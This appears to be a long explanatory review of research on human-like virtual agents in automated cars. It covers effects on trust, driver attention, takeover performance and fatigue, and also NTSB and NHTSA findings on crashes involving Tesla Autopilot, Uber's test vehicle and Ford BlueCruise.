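The type of character may also matter. *Embodying a Virtual Agent in a Self-Driving Car* (Lawson-Guidigbe, Louveton and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate survey of 146 people that compared five designs for a driving assistant. People trusted the human and robotic-human designs more than the animal and robotic-animal ones. This seems to conflict with the game in which people trusted a dog-like agent most, but the players gave that rating after the agents had failed, while the survey asked about early designs that nobody had ridden with yet.

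### More social features

*Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* (2025) tested with 84 people whether two human-like features in an automated car's agent help more than one. The agent called drivers by name, expressed emotions, did both or did neither. People were more likely to attribute feelings and other experiences to the car when the agent did both than when it did only one.

Participants did not trust the car that both called them by name and expressed emotions more as a result. Their behaviour showed less trust in it than in the car that only expressed emotions. They also found it less useful than a car with either feature alone, and were less willing to use it than the car that only called them by name. The study links this to an "uncanny valley of mind", in which a machine is unsettling because it seems to have feelings, rather than because of how it looks. This fits the earlier point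 that a car can seem to have feelings without seeming any better at driving.

Each version had only about 21 participants, and the single features that outperformed the combination differed from measure to measure, so a larger experiment might not reproduce the result. *Deep versus superficial anthropomorphism*, a survey about shared self-driving vehicles, offers limited support. In its 451 responses, superficial human likeness went with higher trust. Deep human likeness went with lower trust, but that relationship was not statistically significant in the sample as a whole.

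### Trust after a pedestrian steps out

A series of experiments at Cardiff University tested whether a human-like assistant can protect trust in a fully self-driving car when it has an accident. Participants watched a video of under two minutes, filmed from inside the car. The car followed a bus from the countryside into a town and began to overtake when the bus stopped. A pedestrian stepped out in front of the bus, and participants learned from a message that the car had hit the pedestrian, who had minor injuries.

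The researchers varied whether Nao, a small humanoid robot, appeared in a corner of the video as if it were on the dashboard. They also varied whether the assistant stayed silent, described the journey in the third person ("the vehicle"), or described it using "I" and "we". In earlier simulator experiments without accidents, people had rated a talking Nao as more competent than a voice alone, and in one of them they had also trusted it more.

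Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, in *Towards Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicles*, reported results from the first 147 people in their sample. Neither the robot nor the style of speech significantly affected trust. The conversational style made the assistant seem warmer and caused less discomfort, and people who felt less discomfort tended to report more trust. The researchers thought effects on competence and blame would probably become clear with the full sample.

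The style of speech did affect blame in the larger sample, but two further experiments had different results. *“Warning!” Benefits and Pitfalls of Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicle Informational Assistants* (Wallbridge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured trust after the accident with one direct question and two longer questionnaires.

| Experiment | People | What the assistant or car did | Trust after the accident | Blame on the car |
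|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 296 | Assistant kept announcing that it was looking for a chance to overtake | No effect of the robot; style of speech mattered on one of three measures | Lower with third-person speech than with silence |
| 2 | 199 | Assistant said it was not looking to overtake until the bus stopped | Higher with the robot on one of three measures | Highest with a silent robot |
| 3 | 192 | Car dealt safely with four stopped buses first | No reliable differences | No reliable differences |

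The team changed the script for the second experiment because some people complained that the car seemed determined to overtake. With the more cautious script, people who heard the conversational voice trusted the car about 18 points more on a 0-to-100 scale if they also saw the robot. But this result came from the single question, and neither longer questionnaire showed a reliable effect of the robot. The evidence that the robot helped is weak because the effect appeared on only one of three measures, in one of three experiments.

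In the third experiment, trust rose after each of the four safe encounters and fell sharply after the accident. Among people who heard the conversational voice, those who also saw the robot lost more trust and ended about 13 points below those who didn't. The theory of disappointed expectations predicts this larger drop, but an analysis of the ratings after the accident alone found no reliable effect of the robot or the speech. The assistant had no control over the car, but some people may have expected it to step in. The robot turned its head to speak, and one participant found it "a bit disconcerting when the AV took its eyes off the road", despite knowing that the robot's eyes weren't doing the sensing.

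Iris seemed to reduce blame, but these experiments cast doubt on whether human-like cues do so reliably. The pedestrian was at fault here, just as the other driver was in the 2014 crash, but blame on the car did not depend consistently on the robot or on how it spoke. The situations differ in important ways, however. The Cardiff participants watched an injury on a home computer, where the robot appeared as a small picture, while the 2014 participants sat in a simulator and were hit themselves.

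### Sixty-six articles together

*How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?*, a 2026 preprint, is a meta-analysis of 66 articles with 5,903 participants. Human-like interfaces did not significantly change trust in automated vehicles compared with interfaces that had no human-like features (average effect 0.04). The average effect was 0.30 for auditory features, such as a human voice, and −0.48 for visual ones. Effects did not differ significantly between superficial and deep human likeness.

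An average near zero can mean that nothing has an effect or that opposite effects cancel out. For example, if the auditory results (0.30) carried twice the weight of the visual ones (−0.48), the average would be 0.04. A carmaker can't rely on the overall average to predict the effect of adding both a voice and a face, because the two effects may not simply add up in one car.

The result for cars is also much lower than the average for AI agents in general. In *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, Zhou, Zhao and Zhao combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust. Part of the gap may come from the kind of evidence. The hologram experiment shows that perceived human likeness can correlate with trust even when the design affects neither. The machines also differ. A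 passenger can judge a car by how it drives, for example by feeling it brake, while someone who asks a chatbot for advice often has little to judge it by except its manner.

### Why a voice might help and a face might not

A voice may raise trust by telling people what the car is about to do, whether or not it sounds human. The first Cardiff experiment gives this explanation some support. People who heard third-person announcements trusted the car slightly more than people who heard nothing, though the difference just missed statistical significance, and trust was no higher when the car spoke as "I". In the other two experiments, however, speech made no reliable difference to trust after the accident.

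A voice probably doesn't raise trust only by giving people information, because it also seems to raise trust when they could have read the same kind of message. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites several experiments in which systems with a voice seemed more human-like and more trustworthy than text-only ones. Most of these systems were not cars. In a car, a voice may have a further practical advantage, because people cannot safely read long messages while they supervise the driving.

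In a doctoral thesis on consumer products, Li combined three experiments with a meta-analysis and found that visual cues mainly make a product seem human in appearance, while verbal cues make it seem to have a human-like mind. If this also holds for cars, and people trust a car because it seems able to think about the traffic, a voice should raise trust more than a pair of eyes. Yet Iris increased perceived mind by 0.65 without a significant increase in stated trust, so it remains uncertain whether a voice that makes a car seem to have a mind also makes people trust it more.

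Faces and bodies may also have drawbacks. A figure on the dashboard takes up attention, and it can look as if it should be watching the road. Wallbridge and colleagues suspect that Nao's arms and legs led people to think it had more control over the car than it did. In the Chinese experiment, the full figure on the dashboard made drivers feel less in control.

The split may also come partly from how researchers set up their comparisons. They often compare a voice with silence, but usually add a face to a system that already talks, as in the Cardiff and hologram experiments. The measured effect of a face is then only what it adds to the effect of the voice. The meta-analysis drew 70 effect sizes from 66 articles, so nearly every article contributed only one. The figures of 0.30 and −0.48 therefore come mostly from different experiments, and differences in the cars, the participants or anything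 else could have contributed to the gap. *In-Vehicle Virtual Agents* (2025), a systematic review, also notes that researchers disagree on what human likeness means, how to build it into an agent and how to measure its effects.

The negative estimate for visual features is particularly hard to reconcile with the individual experiments. The hologram made no reliable difference, the full figure lowered trust only when it stood on the dashboard, and Nao had either no consistent effect or a small positive one. A drop of about half a standard deviation would be large enough to notice in several of these experiments. Until someone varies the voice and the face separately in the same car, the advantage of a voice is only a reasonable guess.

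### Age, familiarity and culture

In the meta-analysis, human-like interfaces tended to raise trust more in studies with older participants. Because this compares different studies, it does not show that a given interface would affect a 70-year-old more than a 25-year-old in the same car. The Cardiff participants were about 41 on average, much older than those in the Iris experiment, but the robot had no consistent effect on them.

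Familiarity with the technology may be one reason for an age trend. In *Driving With Agents*, the more human-like figure increased cognitive trust among people who knew little about in-vehicle information systems (standardised coefficient 0.32) but made no reliable difference among those who knew a lot (−0.05). If older drivers are on average less familiar with such systems, they may respond more to a human-like agent, and the effect could fade as they get used to the car. Nearly all the participants were young, so the experiment could not test this.

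There is even less evidence about how culture affects this trust. The Cardiff team planned to repeat its first experiment in Japan, but all the participants in its 2024 paper were from the United Kingdom. Hardin cites a comparison of Chinese and German users, but it was about how a voice assistant's performance and appearance affect user experience, and people may enjoy an assistant without trusting the car to drive. Comparing the Chinese simulator experiment with the British videos would not show the effect of culture either, because the participants did different things and answered different questions. Carmakers already sell talking characters in China and Europe, where the same face might reassure some drivers and irritate others.

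## Does a human-like agent make drivers less watchful?

A voice that makes people trust a car slightly more may not change how they behave in it. To test whether it does, researchers would keep the driving software, traffic and warnings the same and give only some drivers a human-like agent. They would then record where drivers looked, what else they did, and how quickly and smoothly they took over from the car. Most of the available experiments fall short of this because they compare one agent with another, or an agent with silence. When the comparison is with silence, the drivers with the agent also get extra information or company.

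Most of these studies also simulate Level 3 automation, where drivers may look away, so overreliance would show up as a late or clumsy takeover. Looking away is itself a lapse in a Level 2 car, so the results apply only indirectly to Level 2 cars, which most owners of talking assistants drive today.

Some researchers want drivers to step in less. *Elaborating Feedback Strategies for Maintaining* compared spoken feedback with a virtual co-driver in a virtual-reality test with 38 people, to see whether feedback made drivers more willing to leave control to the car. The argument was that automation can't prevent crashes if people keep overriding it. Whether a hands-off driver is well calibrated or overreliant depends on how well the car would have coped.

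Two experiments described earlier give little sign of an effect on attention. In one, drivers hardly looked away with either Iris or the plain automated car. In the other, giving each system its own voice did not improve how people monitored the driving.

### A robot, a voice and two ways of talking

*Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance* reports a simulator experiment at Virginia Tech that separately varied whether the agent had a body and how it talked, two features that designers usually combine. The 24 participants, aged 19 to 33, each took four drives of about seven minutes, each with a different agent. The agent was either a voice alone or the same voice with Nao, the small humanoid robot from the Cardiff videos, and it spoke either in short notices ("Red light ahead") or conversationally ("We are waiting for the signal to turn green").

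Participants could do what they liked during the drive as long as they were ready to take over. Four times in each drive, the car met something it couldn't handle, such as fog or a jaywalker, and gave participants 4.5 seconds' notice.

| Agent | Average trust (out of 7) | Average takeover time | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, short notices | 5.14 | 1.46 s | 6 |
| Voice, conversational | 5.00 | 1.40 s | 11 |
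| Robot, short notices | 5.36 | 1.42 s | 1 |
| Robot, conversational | 5.21 | 1.42 s | 6 |

People trusted the robot slightly more than the voice alone and thought it more accurate, although both used the same words. But they did not enjoy being around it. Participants complained that its movements and noise distracted them and that it sometimes stared at them. One person chose the agent with the highest average trust as their favourite, while 11 chose the agent with the lowest.

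Eye-tracking data supported the complaint about distraction. With the robot, 12% of the points where people's eyes came to rest were on the robot or a personal device, compared with 7% on a device when there was only a voice. The total time people spent looking at these things did not differ, so glances at the robot may have partly replaced glances at a phone. The reported total of about 290 seconds is hard to reconcile with such small percentages in seven-minute drives. The style of speech did not affect where people looked.

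It made no difference to takeover time either. This is unsurprising because the takeover request had the same wording in every version. The requests lasted between 2.4 and 3 seconds, and people typically switched the automation off after 1.4 seconds, before the request had finished.

The agent had more effect on what drivers did next. At roadworks, where they had to change lane, drivers with a voice-only agent drove more slowly if it was conversational. Drivers with a conversational agent, whether voice-only or robot, also kept a steadier position on the road, and they swerved less sharply in the other emergencies. At the roadworks, drivers swerved more sharply with the robot than without it.

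The claim in the paper's title rests on these results, which are fragile. The researchers tested five measures of takeover quality in two kinds of event for the effects of body, speech and their combination. In about 30 tests, one or two would reach significance by chance even if the agents made no difference. Position on the road is a strange measure of steadiness when the driver has to change lane, and the paper's methods section excludes it for the roadworks. The test statistics for road position and swerving are identical to two decimal places, which may be a misprint.

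The researchers suggest that people drove faster because the short notices irritated them. One participant compared the agent that gave these notices to a backseat driver, but average annoyance ratings did not differ reliably between the two styles.

*Pairing in-vehicle intelligent agents with different levels of automation* (2024) combines three simulator experiments with 73 participants and also reports steadier steering with conversational agents at the lower levels of automation. Its participants probably include the 24 drivers above, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Drivers also looked at distractions more as the level of automation rose, which agrees with the road trials.

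### Did the friendly agent make drivers complacent?

Another result from the Virginia Tech experiment, however, suggests that a conversational agent can make drivers less watchful. Twice in each drive, the researchers froze the simulation and asked six multiple-choice questions about what was around the car, what it meant and what would happen next. Drivers scored lower with the conversational agent than with the one that gave short notices. The researchers attribute this to overreliance and complacency, explaining that drivers felt comfortable with the friendly agent and left it to tell them what they needed to know.

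The eye-tracking data don't support this explanation, since people looked at distractions just as often with either style. They may have faced the road without taking it in, but a simpler possibility is that the wording of the short notices helped drivers answer the questions. A third of the questions required people to predict what would happen. The notices described what was coming ("Exit ahead"), while the conversational lines described what the car was doing ("We are entering a new road").

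People trusted the robot more and glanced at distractions more often with it, yet they scored higher on the questions than with a voice alone. If trust made drivers stop paying attention, their scores should have fallen. The researchers suggest that people noticed the distraction and made up for it by watching more carefully, but did not test this.

*Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023) summarises another experiment, in which drivers in a Level 3 car trusted a submissive voice more than a dominant one and were also more aware of their surroundings when they heard it. In manual driving, the dominant voice improved awareness instead. The effect of a voice on attention can therefore depend on the driver's task, and more trust doesn't always come with less attention.

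Ban and Jeon's review, *In-Vehicle Virtual Agents*, describes human likeness as something designers add to increase drivers' trust, engagement and interaction with the car. Researchers would have to measure whether it also increases overreliance. The Virginia Tech awareness scores recorded what people knew about the road, and the researchers offered overreliance afterwards as an explanation. Every participant had an agent of some kind, so the scores can't show whether having one makes drivers less attentive than having none.

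### When the agent is sometimes wrong

Another Virginia Tech experiment, published in 2023, comes closer to measuring reliance because drivers could ignore requests to take over. A robot in the car asked the 30 participants to take over at roadworks and in bad weather, and if they ignored a request, the car avoided the hazard by itself. The robot's information about the situation was always correct for half of the participants, while one in three pieces was wrong for the other half.

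Each person took two drives. On the first, the robot announced what was happening and immediately explained why. On the second, it made only the announcement unless the driver asked for more, and nine of the 30 drivers never asked.

Drivers with the unreliable robot needed 2.45 seconds on average to take over after it finished asking, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others. At 110 km/h, a car would travel about 28 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds. Yet the two groups did not differ reliably in how much they said they trusted the agent, so a survey alone would not have revealed the delay.

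When the robot explained its reasons only when asked, people also refused its requests more often if it was unreliable. When it gave its reasons unprompted, they complied about equally often whether or not it was reliable. The researchers took this as a sign of overtrust, because a machine that explains itself sounds competent even when part of the explanation is wrong.

This may be true, but the evidence is weak. People refused only nine of the 240 requests in the experiment. Everyone also had the explaining robot first, so by the second drive those with the unreliable robot had spent more time with it and could have noticed more of its mistakes, which could explain their refusals just as well.

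Relying on the agent is also different from relying on the driving software. A driver who obeys a request to take over is following the agent's advice, which may be automation bias if the advice is poor, but is leaving less to the software. Too much trust in the agent might make a driver quicker to resume control. The danger comes when the agent says nothing about a hazard, or says that all is well, and the driver trusts it. This experiment did not include such a case. It also did not vary human likeness, because both of its agents were humanoid robots.

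Liking the agent did not seem to make takeovers worse either. In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, 48 students spent 12 minutes writing about something that had made them happy or angry, or about an ordinary day. They then drove with a reliable and an unreliable robot. Happy students with the reliable robot felt stronger emotional trust in it, and they took over more smoothly than students in other moods did with the unreliable one. Most other driving measures did not differ. Because the robot's reliability changed along with the students' feelings about it, we can't tell whether affection caused the smoother driving.

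### An assistant against beeps and vibrations

The hologram experiment in *Anthropomorphic Design and Self-Reported Behavioral Trust* included a car without an agent. One takeover request came 60 seconds before a motorway exit. The other came after a sensor failure in dense traffic, with a stopped vehicle ahead, another vehicle in the blind spot, and ten seconds to act.

According to the paper's abstract, the assistant improved reaction time in one of the two situations. A reviewer's comment in the published peer-review record implies that the assistant made no major difference to reaction time when the request was urgent. The improvement was therefore probably in the situation where drivers had a minute to spare and a quicker response is worth less. Another reviewer pointed out that the experimental group had only 12 people.

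Lawson-Guidigbe lists the effect on performance among the more surprising results in the doctoral thesis behind the experiment, *Assistant virtuel anthropomorphique pour la confiance dans la conduite automatisée* (2022). Human likeness probably didn't cause the effect, because participants did not find the versions with an assistant reliably more human-like than the one without. The cause may instead be that the assistant told people why they had to act, for example that the car needed to take the next exit. A recorded announcement with no personality might have worked equally well.

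Trust varied with what the car did. The typical rating was between 9 and 9.5 in all three versions after the leisurely request, and between 7 and 8 after the sensor failure. The assistant made no reliable difference to either rating.

### Talking to stay awake

Some researchers hope that a human-like agent will make drivers more watchful. A driver with nothing to do for an hour becomes drowsy and bored, a state known as passive fatigue, and an agent that starts a conversation might prevent it.

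Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, tested this in a prototype car with Level 3 automation on a closed rural track in Queensland. Their 40 participants had an average age of 57. Each watched videos for 35 minutes while the car drove, then sat through seven three-minute laps with nothing to do. On the sixth lap, an agent called Zoe, which ran on an OpenAI large language model, talked with 25 of them for two minutes. It asked what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. Zoe did not speak to the other 15.

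Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9, where a higher number means sleepier.

| Group | Before the drive | Before the sixth lap | After the sixth lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with Zoe (25 people) | 3.16 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| No conversation (15 people) | 3.13 | 4.07 | 4.67 |

Sleepiness fell by about 1.1 points in the first group and rose by 0.6 in the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = .006). In-car videos showed people scanning their surroundings when Zoe asked about them, and fidgeting less during and after the conversation. Some still yawned and blinked slowly. One person reached for the steering wheel when the voice first spoke, then relaxed on realising it was only making conversation. If the same voice chats every day, drivers may stop reacting to it like that, even when the message is urgent.

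The final rating came just after the conversation, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. A driver who feels less sleepy may still not be ready to drive. Every session ended with a request to take over, but Cockram and colleagues left the responses out of their analysis.

They do describe an earlier simulator project on takeovers, by Mahajan and others. In a 30-minute Level 3 drive, a voice delivered recorded hazard alerts, reminders and small talk every three minutes. Drivers who heard the voice felt less sleepy than those who didn't, and had no microsleeps. In a follow-up, drivers with the voice were 39% more likely to take over successfully. This is the most direct evidence that a talking agent can help drivers, though the hazard alerts may have helped as much as the conversation.

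It is also unclear whether the agent has to resemble a person. Cockram and colleagues cite another simulator experiment in which a co-driver and a trivia game both delayed signs of fatigue, and the game kept people more engaged over time. Having something to respond to may be enough. The Queensland experiment can't rule this out because nobody in its comparison group had a radio programme or a quiz.

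Several participants thought Zoe itself could distract drivers. One worried that drivers would take their eyes off the road to answer a question about what was around them. Nearly everyone agreed that the agent woke people up, but some found it dull or disliked talking to a machine, and wouldn't want it in their own car.

Two differences may explain the seemingly conflicting Queensland and Virginia Tech results. A seven-minute drive gives people little time to become drowsy, so a conversation has little fatigue to relieve. Also, Zoe asked drivers to look around and report what they saw, while the Virginia Tech agent told them what was happening. It seems plausible that questions make drivers look around and that reports give them less reason to, but none of these experiments compared the two directly.

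### How many drivers would it take?

Apart from the combined set of 73, none of these experiments had more than 48 participants. If human likeness affects attention mainly through trust, these samples are far too small to detect the effect.

The meta-analysis of automated vehicles estimates that auditory features such as a voice raise trust by 0.30 standard deviations. If trust had a correlation of −0.3 with how closely drivers monitor the road (a value chosen only for illustration), the voice would reduce monitoring by 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations. This assumes that the correlation is causal and that the voice affects monitoring only through trust.

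A study comparing two groups would need nearly 2,000 people per group to have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.09 at the usual 5% significance level. This figure comes from a common approximation for the number needed in each group, 16/d², where d is the standardised effect (here, 16/0.09²).

With 24 people per group, the chance of detecting the effect would be about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm if there were no effect. A significant result would also exaggerate the effect, because the measured difference would have to be at least 0.57 standard deviations, more than six times the true one, to reach significance in groups that small. Small experiments on this question should therefore produce mostly null results and occasionally a large effect that later studies fail to repeat.

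Testing each driver both with and without the voice reduces the number of people needed, because each driver is compared with themselves. If drivers' two scores correlate at 0.7, the number needed drops to about 590 in total. The Virginia Tech experiment used this design, but with 24 people it could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.45 or more.

The same calculation gives the odd prediction that faces would make drivers more watchful, by 0.14 standard deviations, because visual features lowered trust by 0.48 in the meta-analysis. A study would need about 770 people per group to detect that effect.

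Human-like agents may also affect attention without changing trust. A robot can draw the driver's gaze, a voice can give a warning, and a conversation can make a sleepy driver more alert. Such effects could be much larger than 0.09, as the sleepiness ratings suggest, and a modest experiment could detect them. But small experiments are bound to miss the slow, indirect effect in which drivers come to like a voice and then watch the road less.

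An effect of 0.09 standard deviations could matter if it came from long delays in a few drivers. In the Virginia Tech comparison of agents, takeover times had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a second, so an effect of that size would delay the average takeover by about 0.02 seconds, or 70 centimetres at 110 km/h. The average would rise by the same amount if 49 drivers in 50 reacted exactly as before and the fiftieth took a full second longer, travelling another 31 metres before reacting.

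## What do crashes show about overreliance?

Researchers can stage a near-collision in a simulator, but evidence about harm has to come from real crashes. The most detailed accounts are by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It determines probable causes and recommends changes, but does not assign blame or legal liability.

### Mountain View, March 2018

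On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work on a motorway in Mountain View, California. Autopilot, the Level 2 system in his Tesla Model X, had been steering and controlling speed for almost 19 minutes. Ahead, an exit lane split off to the left of his lane. A widening triangle of paved ground, closed to traffic, separated the two lanes and had a concrete barrier at its far end.

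The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds from data stored in the car. About 5.9 seconds and 170 metres before impact, Autopilot steered left into the triangle and detected no hands on the wheel. Two seconds later it no longer detected the car it had been following, so it began to accelerate from 100 km/h towards the 121 km/h the driver had set. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not respond, because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles, not barriers. The driver neither braked nor steered. The car struck the barrier's crash cushion at 114 km/h, and he died in hospital.

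Investigators could not establish exactly why Autopilot turned. The line on the right of the triangle had faded, and Tesla's engineers thought the system had briefly lost track of its lane or followed the clearer line on the left.

The driver had told his family and a friend that Autopilot had steered towards this spot many times. Four days before the crash he texted the friend, in Chinese, that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's data contained two incidents that fitted his account, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds.

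On the day of the crash, a strategy game was open on the driver's phone, which was transferring data at a rate typical of online play. The game had also been active during his commute on each of the four previous mornings, while Autopilot was on. The NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him, though it could not tell from the data whether he was holding the phone.

This was overreliance, but simple overtrust doesn't easily explain it, because he knew that the car could fail at this place. Perhaps he expected to catch the error as he had before, or the game made him lose track of where he was.

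The car did little to bring his attention back. It measured attention by the slight turning force of hands on the steering wheel, and on this kind of road it waited up to three minutes before the first visual alert. It had issued two visual alerts and one audible warning earlier in the trip, but none in the last 15 minutes. For 43% of the final minute, it detected no hands on the wheel.

The NTSB said the probable cause was Autopilot's steering error and the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction and overreliance. It added that ineffective monitoring had "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness". Soon after the crash, Tesla said it could only have happened if the driver was not paying attention, according to Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. That may well be true, but it does not explain why the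 car left its lane or why it let him stop watching for so long.

His death also had a cause unrelated to automation. Another driver had hit the crash cushion 11 days earlier at more than 120 km/h and survived, but the impact crushed it and the state had not yet replaced it. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have lived if the cushion had been working.

### A professional operator in Tempe

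Five days before the Mountain View crash, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over when necessary.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had never reprimanded her, and had rewarded her performance a few months earlier. On the night of the crash, her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. A camera in the car recorded her looking down towards the phone for nearly a third of the journey, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened.

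The system detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second at that point, partly to avoid braking for false alarms and partly to let the operator act.

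She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with ideal sensors and that braking switched on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 16 km/h in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two operators to one. Supervisors had video of the operators but said they rarely reviewed it.

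The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for doing too little to counter it. The operator was trained and paid to watch the road, but that was evidently not enough to keep her attention on it. We can't tell how common the problem was among Uber's 254 operators in Tempe because supervisors seldom checked for it.

### From inattention to overreliance

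The NTSB also attributed three other Tesla crashes partly to overreliance. Autopilot was on in all of them.

| Crash | What the Tesla hit | Outcome for its driver |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | A lorry's trailer crossing the road | Died |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | A parked fire engine | Reported no injuries |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | A concrete barrier's crash cushion | Died |
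| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | A lorry's trailer crossing the road | Died |

In Culver City, as in Mountain View, the Tesla had been following another vehicle. That vehicle changed lanes to avoid the fire engine, and the Tesla accelerated into the space it had left. In the two Florida crashes, the lorry drivers had failed to give way. Each time, the NTSB criticised Autopilot's design for letting drivers disengage from driving.

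Investigators infer overreliance from a driver's failure to act, such as not watching the road, but people also fail to watch the road in ordinary cars. The NTSB cites a national survey that found 9.7% of US drivers using a phone at a typical daytime moment in 2018. So a driver's phone use in an automated car does not prove that the automation led to the distraction. The Mountain View logs suggest a link, since the driver played on his phone on five mornings with Autopilot on. But they include no commute that he drove by hand, so we can't tell whether he would also have played without Autopilot.

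### Recalls, inquiries and a verdict

The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, can order recalls. In 2020, the NTSB accused NHTSA of failing to properly investigate how drivers misused Autopilot.

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles. By April 2024, when it closed the case, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to have played a part. It also found 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those it had been visible for at least ten. These 59 crashes are better evidence of inattention than any single crash, because an alert driver can usually react within five seconds.

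Tesla recalled 2 million cars in 2023, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads, to make sure that drivers using Autopilot paid attention, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). The remedy was a software update. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another to check whether the update was adequate.

NHTSA's later inquiries concern Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but still requires constant supervision. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026, The Straits Times reports, NHTSA escalated a separate inquiry into 3.2 million cars because the system might fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. These inquiries are mainly about software errors, but overreliance becomes a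 factor when a driver could have corrected the error and was not watching.

In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on some motorways. Two Mustang Mach-Es using it had hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. NHTSA escalated the inquiry in January 2025 to cover about 129,000 cars. BlueCruise used a camera to check where drivers were looking, so such cameras do not always prevent this kind of crash.

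The best-known verdict came in August 2025, when a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla on Autopilot went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman standing beside it and badly injuring her companion. The driver was looking for a phone he had dropped and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The jury held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third.

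These shares are a judgment about legal responsibility, not an estimate of how often Autopilot's design leads to crashes. The jury also used different evidence than accident investigators would, because US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

### The house in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using an automated system, and 6abc's *Tesla allegedly in autopilot mode crashes into house, woman killed* (2026) put that claim in its headline. But in other early coverage, ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe after a Tesla slams* (2026) said it was unclear what role, if any, the technology played.

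In July, Shepardson (2026) reported preliminary NTSB findings in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. According to these findings, the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 113 km/h on a street with a limit of 48 km/h. A Tesla vice president had already said in June that the driver overrode the system this way.

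Both sets of reports concern the same crash. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) matches the June coverage on the date (19 June), the time (about 8:03 p.m.) and the car (a 2025 Model 3). ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) also names the same driver and victim.

The pedal data show that the driver held down the accelerator, but not why. Police arrested him for manslaughter on 1 July, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July. According to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, the NTSB's final report was 12 to 24 months away. On the present evidence, the crash in Katy does not count as a case of overreliance, because a driver who holds down the accelerator has taken control of the speed from the machine.

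A similar correction followed a crash in Spring, Texas, in April 2021 that killed both people in a Tesla. Police said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, according to Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021). Security footage showed the owner getting into that seat, and six months later the NTSB (2021) concluded from the steering wheel and the car's data that someone had been sitting there on impact.

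### What crash counts leave out

In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal US crashes from companies' filings with NHTSA (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). The filings record whether automation was engaged, but redactions limit what the public can learn about how a crash happened.

Under NHTSA's reporting order, a crash can count as one with the system "engaged" if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A driver who switched it off or overrode it 20 seconds before the crash would still appear in the data. This rule stops companies from leaving out crashes in which the system shut off just before impact, but the count also includes crashes the automation may have had nothing to do with.

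Totals from NHTSA's special crash investigations don't cover every relevant crash, because the agency chooses which crashes to investigate in this way. Shepardson reports nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 of Tesla crashes thought to involve driver assistance, with about two dozen deaths. ABC News reports 46 investigations and more than a dozen fatal crashes. Both may be right, because one crash can kill several people.

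The largest gap in the crash data is the number of miles driven with these systems on. Suppose 24 people died in crashes with a system on. If the cars had covered 2 billion miles with it on, the rate would be 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the recent US average for all driving. Over 10 billion miles, the rate would be a fifth of that. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report both the crashes and the miles driven with such systems on. In 2020 the NTSB classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

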